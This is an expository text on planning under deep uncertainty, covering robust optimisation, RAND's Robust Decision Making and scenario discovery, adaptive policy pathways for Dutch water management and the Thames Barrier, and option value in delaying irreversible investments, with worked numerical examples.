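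Their second test had an investor choose among 150 imaginary stocks, where those with higher expected returns were also riskier. With Γ at 0, the investor put everything into the riskiest stock. The expected return was 20 per cent, and the worst result in 10,000 simulations was a loss of 8.9 per cent. With Γ at 15, the investor spread the money widely. The expected return fell to 17.2 per cent, and the worst result was a gain of 12.1 per cent. Raising Γ further eventually stopped being worthwhile. When it went from 40 to 45, the expected return fell from 16.8 to 15.0 per cent, while the worst result improved by only 0.2 percentage points.

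Real stocks tend to fall together, so a real investor would have to give up more return for the same safety. Bertsimas and Sim extend the method to cases where a few common causes drive all the errors, and n then becomes the number of causes. With five causes, the planner needs full protection even to keep the risk at 1 per cent, according to the table. A similar problem arises when each constraint has few uncertain values. In their third test, a standard problem called PILOT4 with 1,000 variables, no constraint had more than 29 uncertain values. With errors of up to 2 per cent in those values, full protection worsened the objective by 7.1 per cent, and accepting a 2.3 per cent risk still worsened it by 6.9 per cent. Under deep uncertainty, one cause such as the climate often affects everything in the plan, so the small loss from protection in the loading example is probably the exception.

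### Allowing for errors in the probabilities

Some planners have enough data to estimate probabilities but not enough to trust the estimate. If they choose the plan that performs best on fifty past observations, it will partly look best because of chance patterns in those fifty. In *distributionally robust optimisation*, the planner considers every probability distribution within a chosen distance, or radius, of the estimate, and picks the plan whose worst expected result across those distributions is best. A common measure is the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another.

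The arithmetic is simple for a group of small generators and batteries that trade electricity as a single plant. *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) uses the formula

worst-case expected cost = expected cost + radius × exposure to the market price.

Suppose one plan has an expected cost of 5,000 and buys 100 megawatt-hours on the market, while another has an expected cost of 5,100 and buys 20. With a radius of 2 per megawatt-hour, the first costs 5,200 in the worst case and the second 5,140, so the operator chooses the second. If the estimated prices are right, the extra protection costs 100. Below a radius of 1.25, the operator would choose the first plan.

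Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, studied how quickly this cost can grow. They compared a distributionally robust controller, which steers a system hit by random disturbances, with an ideal controller that knows the true distribution of the disturbances. If the true distribution lies within the radius ρ, the robust controller's cost exceeds the ideal one by a fraction of at most

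2ρ(2β + ρ)/λ,

where β² is the largest variance of the disturbances in the data, measured in any direction, and λ is their smallest true variance. If all the variances are 1, the extra cost is at most 4 per cent for a radius of 0.01 and 42 per cent for a radius of 0.1, so at first it grows roughly in proportion to the radius. At a radius of 1 the squared term adds a lot, and the limit is 600 per cent.

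In their simulations with only 50 or 100 observations, the true cost fell at first as the radius increased, because a little robustness corrected for the errors in the estimate. The price of robustness was therefore negative over that range, meaning that the robust controller did better than one that treated the estimate as exact. With much larger samples, the estimate was already good, and any increase in the radius raised the cost.

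For small tolerances, the number of observations needed for the guarantee grows as 1/εᵈ, where ε is the extra cost the planner will tolerate and d is the number of random quantities. The simulated system had 14 random quantities, so halving the tolerance would multiply the requirement by about 16,000. Martin and Belgioioso call the required number "prohibitively large" for their example, though the limit on cost often held in the simulations with far fewer observations.

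Some of the caution protects against distributions the planner could rule out. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure*, Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues (2025) consider only distributions in which the uncertain quantities are independent and identically distributed. This makes the plans less conservative but the problem generally intractable, so they solve a series of easier approximations instead.

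The choice of radius still depends on the past being a fair sample of the future. An operator can test several radii on old price data and keep the one that would have worked best. A town planning a reservoir has no rainfall records from the climate it is worried about, so it can't choose a radius this way.

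## Testing strategies against thousands of simulated futures

A town that doesn't know its future rainfall can simulate a proposed reservoir under thousands of possible climates to find out which ones would empty it. Robust Decision Making (RDM), which RAND developed after its dispute over combat models, turns this into a procedure. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes RDM as running the usual analysis backward, starting with a plan and looking for the conditions that would make it fail.

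### From one plan to a better one

The decision-makers and analysts begin by listing four things: the *uncertainties*, which the decision-makers can't control; the *levers*, or actions they could take; the *relationships* between actions and results, usually expressed as a computer model; and the *measures* they will use to judge the results. A strategy is a choice of levers, often with rules for changing them later. The analysts simulate each strategy in many futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, and show the decision-makers what each strategy would gain and lose. The failures suggest better strategies, which the analysts test in the same way.

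In 2007 RAND applied these steps at the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in a fast-growing part of southern California. The agency's 2005 plan was to use 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water, and it did not account for climate change. RAND simulated the plan to 2030 in 200 futures, which differed in the climate, the price of imported water and the agency's success in carrying out the plan, among other things. It measured the total cost of water supply and shortages in each future, and counted a future as a failure if this cost was at least 20 per cent higher than in the future the agency had planned for.

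The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures. Only three of the six uncertain quantities explained the failures, and only in combination. Rainfall had to fall by at least 10 per cent, the amount of rain reaching the aquifers by at least 3 per cent, and climate change had to affect imported supplies more than expected.

RAND then tested a version that began like the 2005 plan but had the agency compare supply with demand every five years and take further measures if the gap grew too large. This version failed in about 30 futures. The agency chose to add early investments in recycling and in storing water from wet years, which lowered the number to 25. Making every proposed investment at once would have removed nearly all the failures. But RAND had no good figures for the cost of the extra investments and ranked the plans by how difficult they would be to carry out, so the comparison doesn't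 show how much robustness costs.

### Finding what the failures have in common

*Scenario discovery* is the search for a short description of the futures in which a strategy fails. It is usually done with an algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which describes those futures with a *box*, a set of ranges for a few quantities, such as rainfall below one level and demand above another.

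In an invented example, a water plan fails in 20 of 100 futures that differ in rainfall and demand. PRIM starts with a box containing all 100 and compares four possible cuts, each of which would remove ten futures.

| Futures removed | Failures removed | Share of failures among the other 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Wettest 10 | 0 | 22% |
| Driest 10 | 6 | 16% |
| 10 with lowest demand | 1 | 21% |
| 10 with highest demand | 5 | 17% |

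PRIM makes the cut that leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining futures, so it removes the wettest ones. It then repeats the comparison with the remaining 90 futures, and so on, a process called *peeling*. The method is described as "patient" because each cut removes only a few futures, which limits the damage from a bad one.

Two numbers describe each box along the way:

coverage = failures in the box ÷ all failures

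density = failures in the box ÷ all futures in the box

| Futures in the box | Failures in the box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 100% | 20% |
| 90 | 20 | 100% | 22% |
| 48 | 19 | 95% | 40% |
| 25 | 16 | 80% | 64% |
| 16 | 13 | 65% | 81% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 100% |

High coverage means fewer missed failures and high density means fewer false alarms, according to the documentation of TMIP-EMAT, a toolkit for exploratory modelling. The analyst has to choose between them, and might stop at 25 futures because shrinking the box to 16 would exclude six harmless futures but miss three more failures. PRIM can then widen the box again wherever this doesn't lower the density, and search for a second box among the futures outside the first.

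EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* uses data from a 2010 article by Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert. Of 882 futures, 89 were cases of interest. One box contained 87 futures, including 67 of these cases, so it had 75 per cent coverage (67 of 89) and 77 per cent density (67 of 87). In this box, the supply of biomass was low, the price of a fallback supply was high, demand responded weakly to price, and cellulosic fuel was expensive. The last of these four conditions failed a significance test. Without it, the box contained 95 futures, including 68 of the cases, and its density fell to 72 per cent. PRIM found no acceptable second box, so the other 21 cases had no simple description. A planner who prepared only for the conditions in the box would be unprepared for almost a quarter of the cases.

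The position of a box can also depend partly on sampling chance. If the true failure rate in a slice is μ and the slice contains n futures, the variance of the estimated rate is μ(1 − μ)/n. With 200 futures and cuts of 5 per cent, the first slice contains 10 futures. If the true failure rate there is 20 per cent, the estimate has a standard error of 13 percentage points, and PRIM could easily remove the wrong slice. *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov, 2019) proposed training a fast statistical model on the simulations, using it to predict failures in many more futures, and running PRIM on the predictions. This helps when the model's mean squared error in a slice is below μ(1 − μ)/n. In tests on electricity-grid simulations and 32 mathematical functions, the method reduced the number of simulations needed by 75 per cent on average.

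*Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), which applies scenario discovery to green urbanism and stress, describes another remedy, which is to run extra simulations near the edges of a box. It also compares PRIM with decision trees, which divide all the futures into boxes at once. Trees often achieve better coverage and density, but analysts have generally found PRIM more useful for policy. In EMA Workbench's example, however, PRIM did better on both measures. The tree's best box contained only 54 of the 89 cases and had a density of 64 per cent.

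### A carbon tax with or without a subsidy

Robalino and Lempert (2000), in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, asked whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for low-emission energy. In standard economic theory, the tax alone is the best policy unless markets fail in some other way. There may be another failure here, because early buyers of a technology can benefit everyone else by lowering its cost and showing how well it works. Nobody knew how large these benefits would be.

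The model simulates a population of producers, or *agents*, in rich countries and the rest of the world. Each agent chooses among energy sources with high emissions (such as coal), medium emissions (gas) or low emissions (renewables or new nuclear plants). The agents differ in how they weigh cost against performance and in how much they dislike risk. They don't know how well a new technology would suit them, so they ask others who have used it. Its cost also falls with use. After N units, the cost is

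C(N) = C₀ × N^(−β)

where C₀ is the cost of the first unit. If β is 0.2, each doubling of N lowers the cost by 13 per cent. The agents' choices determine the cost of energy and the level of emissions, and both affect economic growth.

The model has more than 40 parameters, and many of them had no good estimate. Robalino and Lempert used a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly recombines and alters its best attempts, to find sets of values that passed two tests. The model had to reproduce the energy use and emissions of 1995, and every technology had to take at least 20 years to grow from 1 to 50 per cent of the market. The search produced 1,611 futures, in which annual emissions during the twenty-first century ranged from about 1 billion tons of carbon to more than 30 billion.

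The study compared three adaptive strategies. Under the first, a carbon tax starts at $100 a ton and rises by 5 per cent a year, but drops back to $100 if the world economy shrinks. Under the second, governments pay 40 per cent of the cost of low-emission technology until it has half the market, but stop after 15 years if its share is still below 20 per cent. The third combines the tax and the subsidy. The study measured each strategy's regret, which is how far it fell short of the best of the three, using the present value of world output from 1995 to 2045.

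Comparing the strategies in every possible future would have taken too long. A statistical analysis of the 1,611 futures identified four quantities that strongly affected the spread of low-emission technology: how fast its cost fell, how much agents learned from one another, how widely their preferences differed, and how much they disliked risk. Robalino and Lempert varied these four and the severity of climate damage, and held everything else at its average value.

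The tax alone did best when agents were alike, learned little from one another and gained little from falling costs, while the combined strategy did best when agents differed more and these benefits were larger. The subsidy alone was never viable. When preferences differ, some agents are almost ready to try the new technology. A subsidy persuades them to try it first, and the others benefit from their experience. Very low and very high levels of risk aversion favoured the combined strategy, while intermediate levels favoured the tax.

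Robalino and Lempert then tried to refute their own conclusion. They used a genetic algorithm to search about 5,000 points across the full range of futures for cases in which the tax beat the combined strategy. The only new cases had no learning, or little learning together with identical preferences, or an economy whose growth did not depend on the cost of energy. In some other futures, the results varied so much from run to run that the researchers could not tell which strategy was better.

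They estimated that a policymaker should prefer the combined strategy if she thinks there is at least about a one-in-three chance that the spillovers are important. This break-even point implies that the combined strategy gains roughly twice as much where spillovers are important as it loses where they are not.

*Computational Intelligence for Studying Sustainability Challenges*, a later study that used a different model, found that a carbon tax without coordination between regions was the most expensive policy in most futures. This agrees with the earlier result, although the two studies compared different alternatives. The later study also found many futures in which governments had to keep their policies in place for up to 300 years. Robalino and Lempert counted results only up to 2045, so their comparison left out any climate damage the strategies prevented after that.

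### Letting a computer propose the strategies

Robalino and Lempert chose the details of their tax and subsidy by finding the version of each that performed best under average conditions. Their preliminary checks suggested that this had little effect on the results, but in a problem with dozens of levers, people may never think of the best combination. *Multi-objective RDM* uses an evolutionary search to propose strategies. Lempert listed its expansion among RDM's frontiers in 2019.

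Suppose the search has simulated three ways to supply a town with water.

| Strategy | Cost (millions) | Years with shortages |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 4 |
| Q | 70 | 1 |
| R | 75 | 2 |

Q is cheaper than R and has fewer shortages, so the algorithm discards R. It keeps P and Q, because neither is better on both measures. It then creates new strategies by combining parts of P and Q, such as the reservoir from one and the water-saving rules from the other, and by changing a few details at random. It simulates the new strategies, discards those that another strategy beats on every measure, and repeats this for perhaps hundreds of generations. Comparing the remaining strategies shows what it would cost to avoid each additional year of shortages, so the town can see its options before deciding how much a shortage matters. Analysts then test these strategies in many futures and use PRIM to find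 their weaknesses.

If the search simulates each strategy in only one future, the strategies it keeps may all perform well only in that future. Using more futures takes much more computation. A search with 100 strategies per generation and 200 generations needs 20,000 simulations with one future and 2 million with 100. A thorough search is also likely to find strategies that benefit from mistakes in the model, because it selects strategies by their simulated performance.

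### What the simulations can miss

An ensemble contains only the futures that analysts allow. Robalino and Lempert ruled out any technology that spread much faster than energy technologies had in the past. This was a reasonable use of the evidence, but if a new technology did spread that fast, none of the 1,611 futures would resemble the result. Ranges that are too narrow cause the same problem. The California water plan was in danger if rainfall fell by 10 per cent or more, and analysts who had considered only falls of up to 5 per cent would have missed this.

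Testing a wider range of assumptions can reverse a conclusion. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND tested compensation levels from zero to 100 per cent of uninsured losses. According to Lempert and colleagues, the agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any other level of compensation.

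Simulating more futures doesn't reveal a mistake that all of them share. Robalino and Lempert's agents learn about technology by questioning other agents at random, which they admit is almost certainly a poor picture of real business networks. In an earlier version of their model, climate damage depended on current emissions instead of the accumulated concentration of carbon dioxide, and the combined strategy did relatively less well. They found this by changing the equation, and more runs of the original would not have shown it. *Generative AI for climate governance and acceptability-constrained policy design* suggests using language models as the agents, so that simulated people could hold plausible discussions. That might be more realistic than random questioning, but any bias in the language model would affect every future.

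Counting failures has a weakness like that of Laplace's rule, because the count depends on how the analyst samples the futures. Under deep uncertainty, analysts usually sample each quantity evenly over its range. Suppose a machine could cost anywhere from 10 to 100. If the analyst samples the cost evenly, it exceeds 55 in half the futures. If she instead evenly samples the number of machines that a budget of 1,000 will buy, which also runs from 10 to 100, the cost exceeds 55 in only 9 per cent. A plan that fails when the cost exceeds 55 would look much safer in the second sample, though the range of costs is the same. PRIM would find roughly the same boundary in both samples, so its description of which futures fail is more reliable than the count.

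### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians, who represent all uncertainty with probabilities, object more generally that a planner's choice can imply probabilities the planner hasn't stated. A planner who prefers a strategy because it fails in fewer futures is treating those futures as equally likely. One who adopts the combined carbon strategy to maximise expected output is acting as if the probability of important spillovers were at least one in three. Bayesians argue that planners should state these probabilities so that other people can criticise them and correct them with new evidence.

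RDM can accommodate much of this. Robalino and Lempert point out that when probabilities are available, analysts can apply them to the simulated futures and calculate expected values as usual. When they aren't, analysts can calculate the probability at which the choice would change, as in the carbon study. But that threshold still depends on assumed probabilities. Robalino and Lempert divided the spillover effects into six levels and gave equal weight to the upper five, and different weights could have changed the one-in-three figure.

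A planner can also work with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose she thinks the chance of important spillovers is between 40 and 80 per cent. The combined strategy has the higher expected value at every probability in that range, so she doesn't need to settle on one probability. If her range is 20 to 60 per cent, each strategy has the higher expected value in part of it, and she needs another rule to choose between them. She could, for example, choose the strategy whose lowest expected value across the range is highest, as in distributionally robust optimisation.

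Bayesians object that such rules can make people turn down a guaranteed profit. Knight's second man knows only that an urn contains red and black balls. Suppose he puts the chance of red between 40 and 60 per cent and values each bet by its worst expected result. A bookmaker offers him a ticket for 45 that pays 100 if the ball drawn is red. He values it at 40 and declines. The bookmaker then offers him a ticket at the same price that pays 100 if the same ball is black, and he declines for the same reason. Both tickets together would have cost him 90 and paid 100 whichever colour was drawn. A man with a single probability would buy at least one, because if he thought red was less than 45 per cent likely, he would think black was more than 55 per cent likely.

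He can avoid the mistake by considering the two tickets together, but only if he knows the second offer is coming. Planners often don't know what choices they will face later, so the objection has some force against an individual. It has less force against a committee, because Savage's axioms concern one person's preferences and committee members may not agree on probabilities. Two members who put the chance of important spillovers at 40 and 80 per cent can both vote for the combined strategy without settling their difference. A third who puts it at 20 per cent should vote for the tax, and running the same model in another thousand futures would give her no reason to change her mind.

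## Scheduling changes of course in advance

Committee members who disagree about the best policy for the next fifty years may still agree on what to do first, as long as they can change course later. The California water agency's revised plan allowed for changes by including a review every five years. For such a plan to work, the agency has to decide how large a gap between supply and demand it will accept and make sure it can still take further measures when it wants to.

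Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, set out ten steps for planning changes of course in advance. Planners first turn their objectives into measurable targets and check whether they would miss them in a range of futures without new action. They list possible actions, estimate how long each would meet the targets, and arrange the actions into alternative sequences, or *pathways*. They then choose what to do now, what to monitor and when to switch. The method also includes ideas from RAND's Assumption-Based Planning, in which *shaping* actions make a plan's assumptions more likely to hold and *hedging* actions limit the damage if those assumptions fail.

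### Tipping points and triggers

An *adaptation tipping point* is the condition at which an action stops meeting its target. For a flood wall, it might be a sea-level rise of 0.6 metres. Engineers can work out that level from the wall and the safety standard without a climate forecast. They need scenarios only to estimate when the sea will reach it, a date that Haasnoot and colleagues call the action's *sell-by date*. If the sea rises 6 millimetres a year, the wall lasts 100 years, and at 15 millimetres it lasts 40.

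Planners save work when the science changes if they keep a strategy's tipping points separate from the dates they expect to reach them. After Dutch meteorologists published new climate scenarios in 2006, planners had to revise strategies that relied on the old ones, but planners who know the tipping points have to revise only the dates.

Suppose a replacement for the wall takes 20 years to build. The planners must start before the sea reaches the tipping point, at

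trigger = tipping point − (rate of rise × construction time).

| Rate of rise | Wall lasts | Start building in | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mm a year | 100 years | year 80 | 0.48 m |
| 15 mm a year | 40 years | year 20 | 0.30 m |

No single trigger level works for both rates of rise, so the level has to depend on the rate. If the planners fix the trigger at 0.48 metres and the sea rises by 15 millimetres a year, they will start building in year 32 and finish in year 52, when the sea has risen 0.78 metres. If they fix it at 0.30 metres and the sea rises by 6 millimetres a year, they will finish 30 years before they need to. At 30 millimetres a year, the trigger would be zero and the planners would have to start building at once.

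The trigger depends on the average rate of sea-level rise over the 20 years of construction, which the planners can't measure in advance. If the rate is 6 millimetres a year when they decide and increases by 0.2 each year, the sea will rise 0.16 metres during construction, instead of 0.12 at a constant rate, and the trigger should be 0.44 metres. They still need a forecast, but only for 20 years instead of 100. Millner and Heyen's planner could also manage with shorter forecasts because she could adjust later.

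Planners can shorten the forecast further by doing some of the work early, such as design and permits. If these take 8 of the 20 years, 12 years of construction remain. The triggers become 0.53 metres at the slower rate and 0.42 metres at the faster one, so a mistake about the rate matters less.

### A map of possible routes

Planners draw the pathways as a diagram that looks like a metro map. Each line is an action, and it runs from left to right through time until its tipping point. At the stations, planners can change to another action. Every complete route meets the targets to the end of the period, so planners choose between routes by comparing costs, side effects and how many later choices each leaves open.

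Haasnoot, Middelkoop and colleagues first tried this in *Exploring pathways for sustainable water management in river deltas* (2012), using the Waas, the imaginary river that McPhail and colleagues later used to compare robustness rules. They simulated a century of weather ten times under each of three climate scenarios, which gave 30 futures. One problem was low water, which had stopped the river's large cargo ships on an average of 29 days a year. An option reached its tipping point when low water stopped ships for more than 2 per cent of the year, about seven days, four years in a row.

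| Option | Cost over 100 years (million euros) | How long it meets the target |
|---|---|---|
| Medium ships | 40 | Fails almost at once |
| Small ships | 40 | 100 years in every future |
| Small-scale dredging | 0.015–0.02 | 94 years on average, 81 in the most extreme climate scenario |
| Large-scale dredging | 0.18–0.22 | 100 years in every future |

A sensible plan is to start with small-scale dredging and move to large-scale dredging or small ships if low water becomes more common. Large-scale dredging from the start would also work in every future, but it would cost about ten times as much and might never be necessary. The dredging costs look far too low for a real river, so their ratio is more useful than the amounts. The problem is also easy, because dredging a little now doesn't prevent more dredging later.

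Floods were harder to plan for. A flood policy failed when total damage passed 2.5 billion euros, roughly the cost of two floods that each inundated two of the five protected areas. Its sell-by date therefore depended heavily on when the big floods came, and varied widely even within one climate scenario. Haasnoot and colleagues concluded that natural variability mattered more than climate change for these decisions. They also tried damage limits half and twice as high, to represent societies with different attitudes to risk, and found that this changed the dates more than switching climate scenarios did.

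Some of the simulated policies had adaptation built in. Under three of the dike policies, the authorities kept raising the dikes as they recorded higher river flows, while a scheme to give the river more room stayed the same size. In the most extreme climate scenario, two of these dike policies performed better than the larger version of that scheme, although that version did better across all the scenarios combined. No flood policy, including those that adapted, met all its targets in the most extreme scenario.

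### The Rhine delta

In their 2013 article, Haasnoot and colleagues applied the full method to the IJsselmeer, a large lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry summers. They wanted no floods, no harm to nature, and a water shortage at most once in ten years for the next century. These are some of the options for water supply.

| Action | Sell-by date |
|---|---|
| Manage the lake level more flexibly | 2030–2040 |
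| Raise the lake slightly, using existing structures | 2050–2060 |
| Use water more efficiently in the surrounding regions | 2050–2070 |
| Raise the lake further and adapt the structures | 2070–2090 |
| Switch to crops that tolerate drought or salt | after 2100 |

Preferred routes were drawn for three kinds of stakeholder: people who want the government to control the water, people who put the environment first, and people who trust markets and technology. The routes ended differently, but all three groups could accept more efficient water use as a first step. The resulting plan combined this step with flexible lake levels and research into hardier crops. The lake would not need to be raised substantially before about 2080, but planning rules would restrict building around it to keep that option open.

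Haasnoot and colleagues describe the plan as illustrative. No fast model of the delta existed, so they estimated the sell-by dates from expert judgement and earlier studies, and assumed that the climate and the economy would change at a steady rate. Newer model results showed that the dates matched a target of a shortage only once in 100 years, much stricter than the intended once in ten years. Under the intended target, existing policy would last about 50 years instead of 30.

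The Delta Programme is the Dutch government's long-term effort to protect the country from floods and secure its fresh water. It put the IJsselmeer example in its guide to adaptive planning, then adopted the method and helped develop it. Its planners' task was harder than the example suggests, because they had to draw pathways for several regions that affect one another. If they send more of the Rhine's water to the IJsselmeer, for instance, less flows west, where it holds back salt water from the sea. The programme's adoption of the method is good evidence that officials find the maps useful, but it doesn't show that their decisions have improved.

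### The Thames Estuary

London has a longer record of revising such a plan. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, has protected the city from storm surges since the early 1980s. The Environment Agency and its partners published their plan in 2012, and the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) describes it as a set of pathways with a framework for switching between them. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) list two of the main dates, which the agency changed after the first full review.

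| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide how to replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Replace the barrier | 2070 | 2070 |

The sea had risen about as fast as the 2012 plan assumed, which gave no reason to replace the barrier earlier. But the agency was closing the gates more often, and Brand and Haigh explain that closures must average no more than 50 a year to leave time for maintenance. They describe a tool that projects future closures by simulating many combinations of sea level, tides, storm surges and river flow. Its results led the agency to change a deadline. Higher walls upstream would reduce the number of closures because the agency could then leave the gates open for higher tides. The barrier therefore had a second tipping point, when closures leave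 too little time for maintenance, and planners would have missed it if they had monitored only the sea level.

Closures are a noisy signpost, however. According to e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, there were 35 in the 1990s, 75 in the 2000s and 74 in the 2010s. About two-thirds of those in the 2010s came in 2013–14 alone, so the similar totals for the last two decades may not mean that closures had stopped increasing. Many closures are for river floods, when the gates keep the tide out to make room for water from upstream. Ivan Haigh says in the same article that if closures for river floods continue, the barrier will reach the end of its life by 2030 or 2035. He is fairly confident that it could last until 2050 or 2060 if the agency stopped these closures, forecast more accurately and eventually raised London's walls.

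On 6 August 2026 the Environment Agency added a summary of its fifteen-year monitoring review to the plan's official page, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). Eleven days later the Financial Times reported that the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, according to a summary by the Russian news agency РИА Новости, *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026). Unnamed officials told the newspaper that heavy use had worn the barrier and interfered with repairs. They expected 50 closures a year by 2035, which would use up the whole maintenance allowance.

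If they are right, a decision in 2040 could be too late. The 2023 timetable allows 30 years between the decision and the new barrier. The agency may not need all of that time, but if it does, a barrier needed by 2060 requires a decision by 2030, and one needed by 2050 required a decision by 2020.

### Why planners miss the turning

Natural variability can hide a change until it is too late to respond. Suppose a flood that used to have a 1 per cent chance of happening each year now has a 2 per cent chance. The probability of 20 years without one falls only from 82 to 67 per cent, so two decades without a flood are only weak evidence that the risk has not doubled. Haasnoot and colleagues warn that peak river flows are a poor signpost for this reason, and recommend monitoring quantities that change gradually, such as sea level, population and land use.

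Even a signpost that changes gradually takes years to measure accurately. If the yearly average sea level varies randomly around its trend with a standard deviation of 30 millimetres, ten years of measurements give the rate of rise with a standard error of 3.3 millimetres a year. For the wall that takes 20 years to replace, that error moves the trigger by 66 millimetres. Twenty years of measurements reduce the standard error to 1.2 millimetres a year and the error in the trigger to 23 millimetres. But at the faster rate of rise, the planners should start building in year 20, so they can't wait much longer for better data.

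Planners may also read the signpost correctly and still do nothing. Some avoid stating a precise target, and without one nobody can show that a plan has reached its tipping point. Divided responsibility can also make action harder. The Environment Agency's *Have your say on future of Thames Estuary flood risk* reports that the agency is responsible for only 12 per cent of more than 3,000 flood defences in London, so most of the work falls to other owners. The agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the plan up to 2100 at £16.2 billion, about 50 per cent more than the 2012 estimate, and PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* reports that it is unclear who will pay.

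One remedy is to give each task an owner and a date. Under the Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary*, the agency, councils and owners have until 2030 to produce a joint plan for raising the defences, and the upstream owners have until 2050 to finish the work. Haasnoot and colleagues also advise planners to have proposals ready for moments when action is easier, such as a drought that raises public support or routine maintenance that opens up a sluice or dam. The London deadlines have not passed, so it is not yet known whether the owners will act. The 2023 review shows that monitoring can lead an agency to revise its timetable, though that costs less than building walls.

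Proving that the whole method works is harder. Haasnoot and colleagues quote the designers of Assumption-Based Planning as saying that following one plan over time proves little without a competing plan to compare it with. London can't try two plans on its one estuary, so researchers have to make that comparison mostly in simulations.

An early action can also close a later route. If the Dutch keep the IJsselmeer at its present level by installing much larger pumps, they protect the surrounding land from floods but give up the supply options that depend on a higher lake. Planners can see such conflicts on a pathway map before anyone builds, and can then pay to keep a route open. The Thames budget includes money to secure land for future defences, and the agency has kept open every option for replacing the barrier until it decides. How much planners should pay to keep a route open depends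 on how much money being able to wait is worth. Building restrictions around the IJsselmeer cost landowners money every year, even if the lake never has to rise.

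## Valuing delay and flexibility as options

Landowners around the IJsselmeer pay for an opportunity that the Dutch may never use. *Option value* is what economists call the extra value a choice has because it leaves later choices open, and they can calculate it in simple cases.

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) gives the example of a government planning a canal through Everglades National Park. Digging the canal would permanently damage the park, but a government that waits can still dig later. A conventional analysis compares the canal's benefits with the costs of construction and lost recreation. It omits the value of being able to decide after learning more about what the canal or the park is worth, which the government loses once it digs. The government should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the construction and recreation costs by some margin.

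*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) was among the first papers to make this argument formally, and the economist Claude Henry made it in the same year. According to *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013), they showed that the usual rule of going ahead if expected benefits exceed expected costs can fail when a change is irreversible and the planner will learn more later. Work in finance separately reached a similar conclusion, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought to a wide audience in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*.

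### A plant that can wait a year

The book's best-known example also appears in *TIØ 1*, lecture notes by Siddiqui. A company can build a plant for 1,600 that will produce one unit a year forever, with no running costs. The unit sells for 200 this year. Next year the price will rise to 300 or fall to 100, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 per cent, so an income of 1 a year forever, starting next year, is worth 10 today.

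If the company builds now, it pays 1,600 and earns 200 this year. It expects to earn an average of 200 a year after that, which is worth 2,000 today. The investment is worth a net 600, so under the usual rule the company should build.

If the company waits, it will build only if the price rises. In today's money, paying 1,600 next year costs 1,455, and an income of 300 a year is worth 3,000. The company gains 1,545 half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of 773, so waiting is worth about 173 more than building now.

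The delay costs the company 55, because it loses a year's sales of 200 but saves 145 in interest. In return, the company can cancel the plant if the price turns out to be low, which avoids a loss of 455. The chance of a low price is one half, so the option to cancel is worth 227. The general rule in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) is to invest only when deferring would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth.

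The company doesn't need a precise forecast to apply this rule. If q is the probability of the high price,

value of building now = 2,000q − 400

value of waiting = 1,545q.

Waiting is better whenever q, the probability of the high price, is below 0.88. A manager who puts q at 0.3 and one who puts it at 0.8 should therefore both vote to wait. Under the usual rule, the company would build now whenever q is above 0.2.

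How far the price could fall matters more. If next year's price will be either 250 or 150, the company will want a plant in both cases, so learning the price first would not change its decision. Waiting is then worth 545 and building now is worth 600. The difference of 55 is the same at both prices, so the company should build now whatever the odds. With a low price of 120, it should wait only if that price has at least a 21 per cent chance, and with a low price of 50, a 6 per cent chance is enough.

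The size of the possible price rise doesn't affect the decision whether to wait. If the price rises, the company ends up with a plant whether it waited or not, so a higher price adds the same amount to the value of both choices. Siddiqui calls this the "bad news principle".

With the original prices, the choices compare as follows.

| Choice | Price rises to 300 | Price falls to 100 | Largest regret |
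|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 1,600 | −400 | 400 |
| Wait a year | 1,545 | 0 | 55 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 1,600 |

If the official forecast is for the high price, the price of robustness for waiting is 55, or about 3 per cent. At equal odds, a company with a perfect forecast would average 800. That forecast would be worth 200 to a company that had to build now or never, but 27 to one that could wait. Waiting achieves most of what perfect foresight would because, in this example, the company learns the future price at no cost after a year.

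Economists value this option in two ways. The *quasi-option value* of Arrow, Fisher and Henry is the value of the information to someone who has decided to wait, here 227. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is what the company gains from being able to wait, after subtracting the cost of delay, here 173. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) examined how the two are related, and Traeger worked out the exact difference. A planner still has to compare the quasi-option value with the cost of delay, but must not subtract that cost again from Dixit and Pindyck's option value.

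### How long to wait

If the plant's price can rise or fall by half next year and then settles, Siddiqui calculates that the company should build at once only if today's price is above 249. Most prices keep changing after a year. If the price can rise or fall again the year after, the threshold rises to 301.

McDonald and Siegel extended this to a project whose value changes continually and at random. Let V be the present value of the project's benefits and F the cost of building. The planner should build when V reaches

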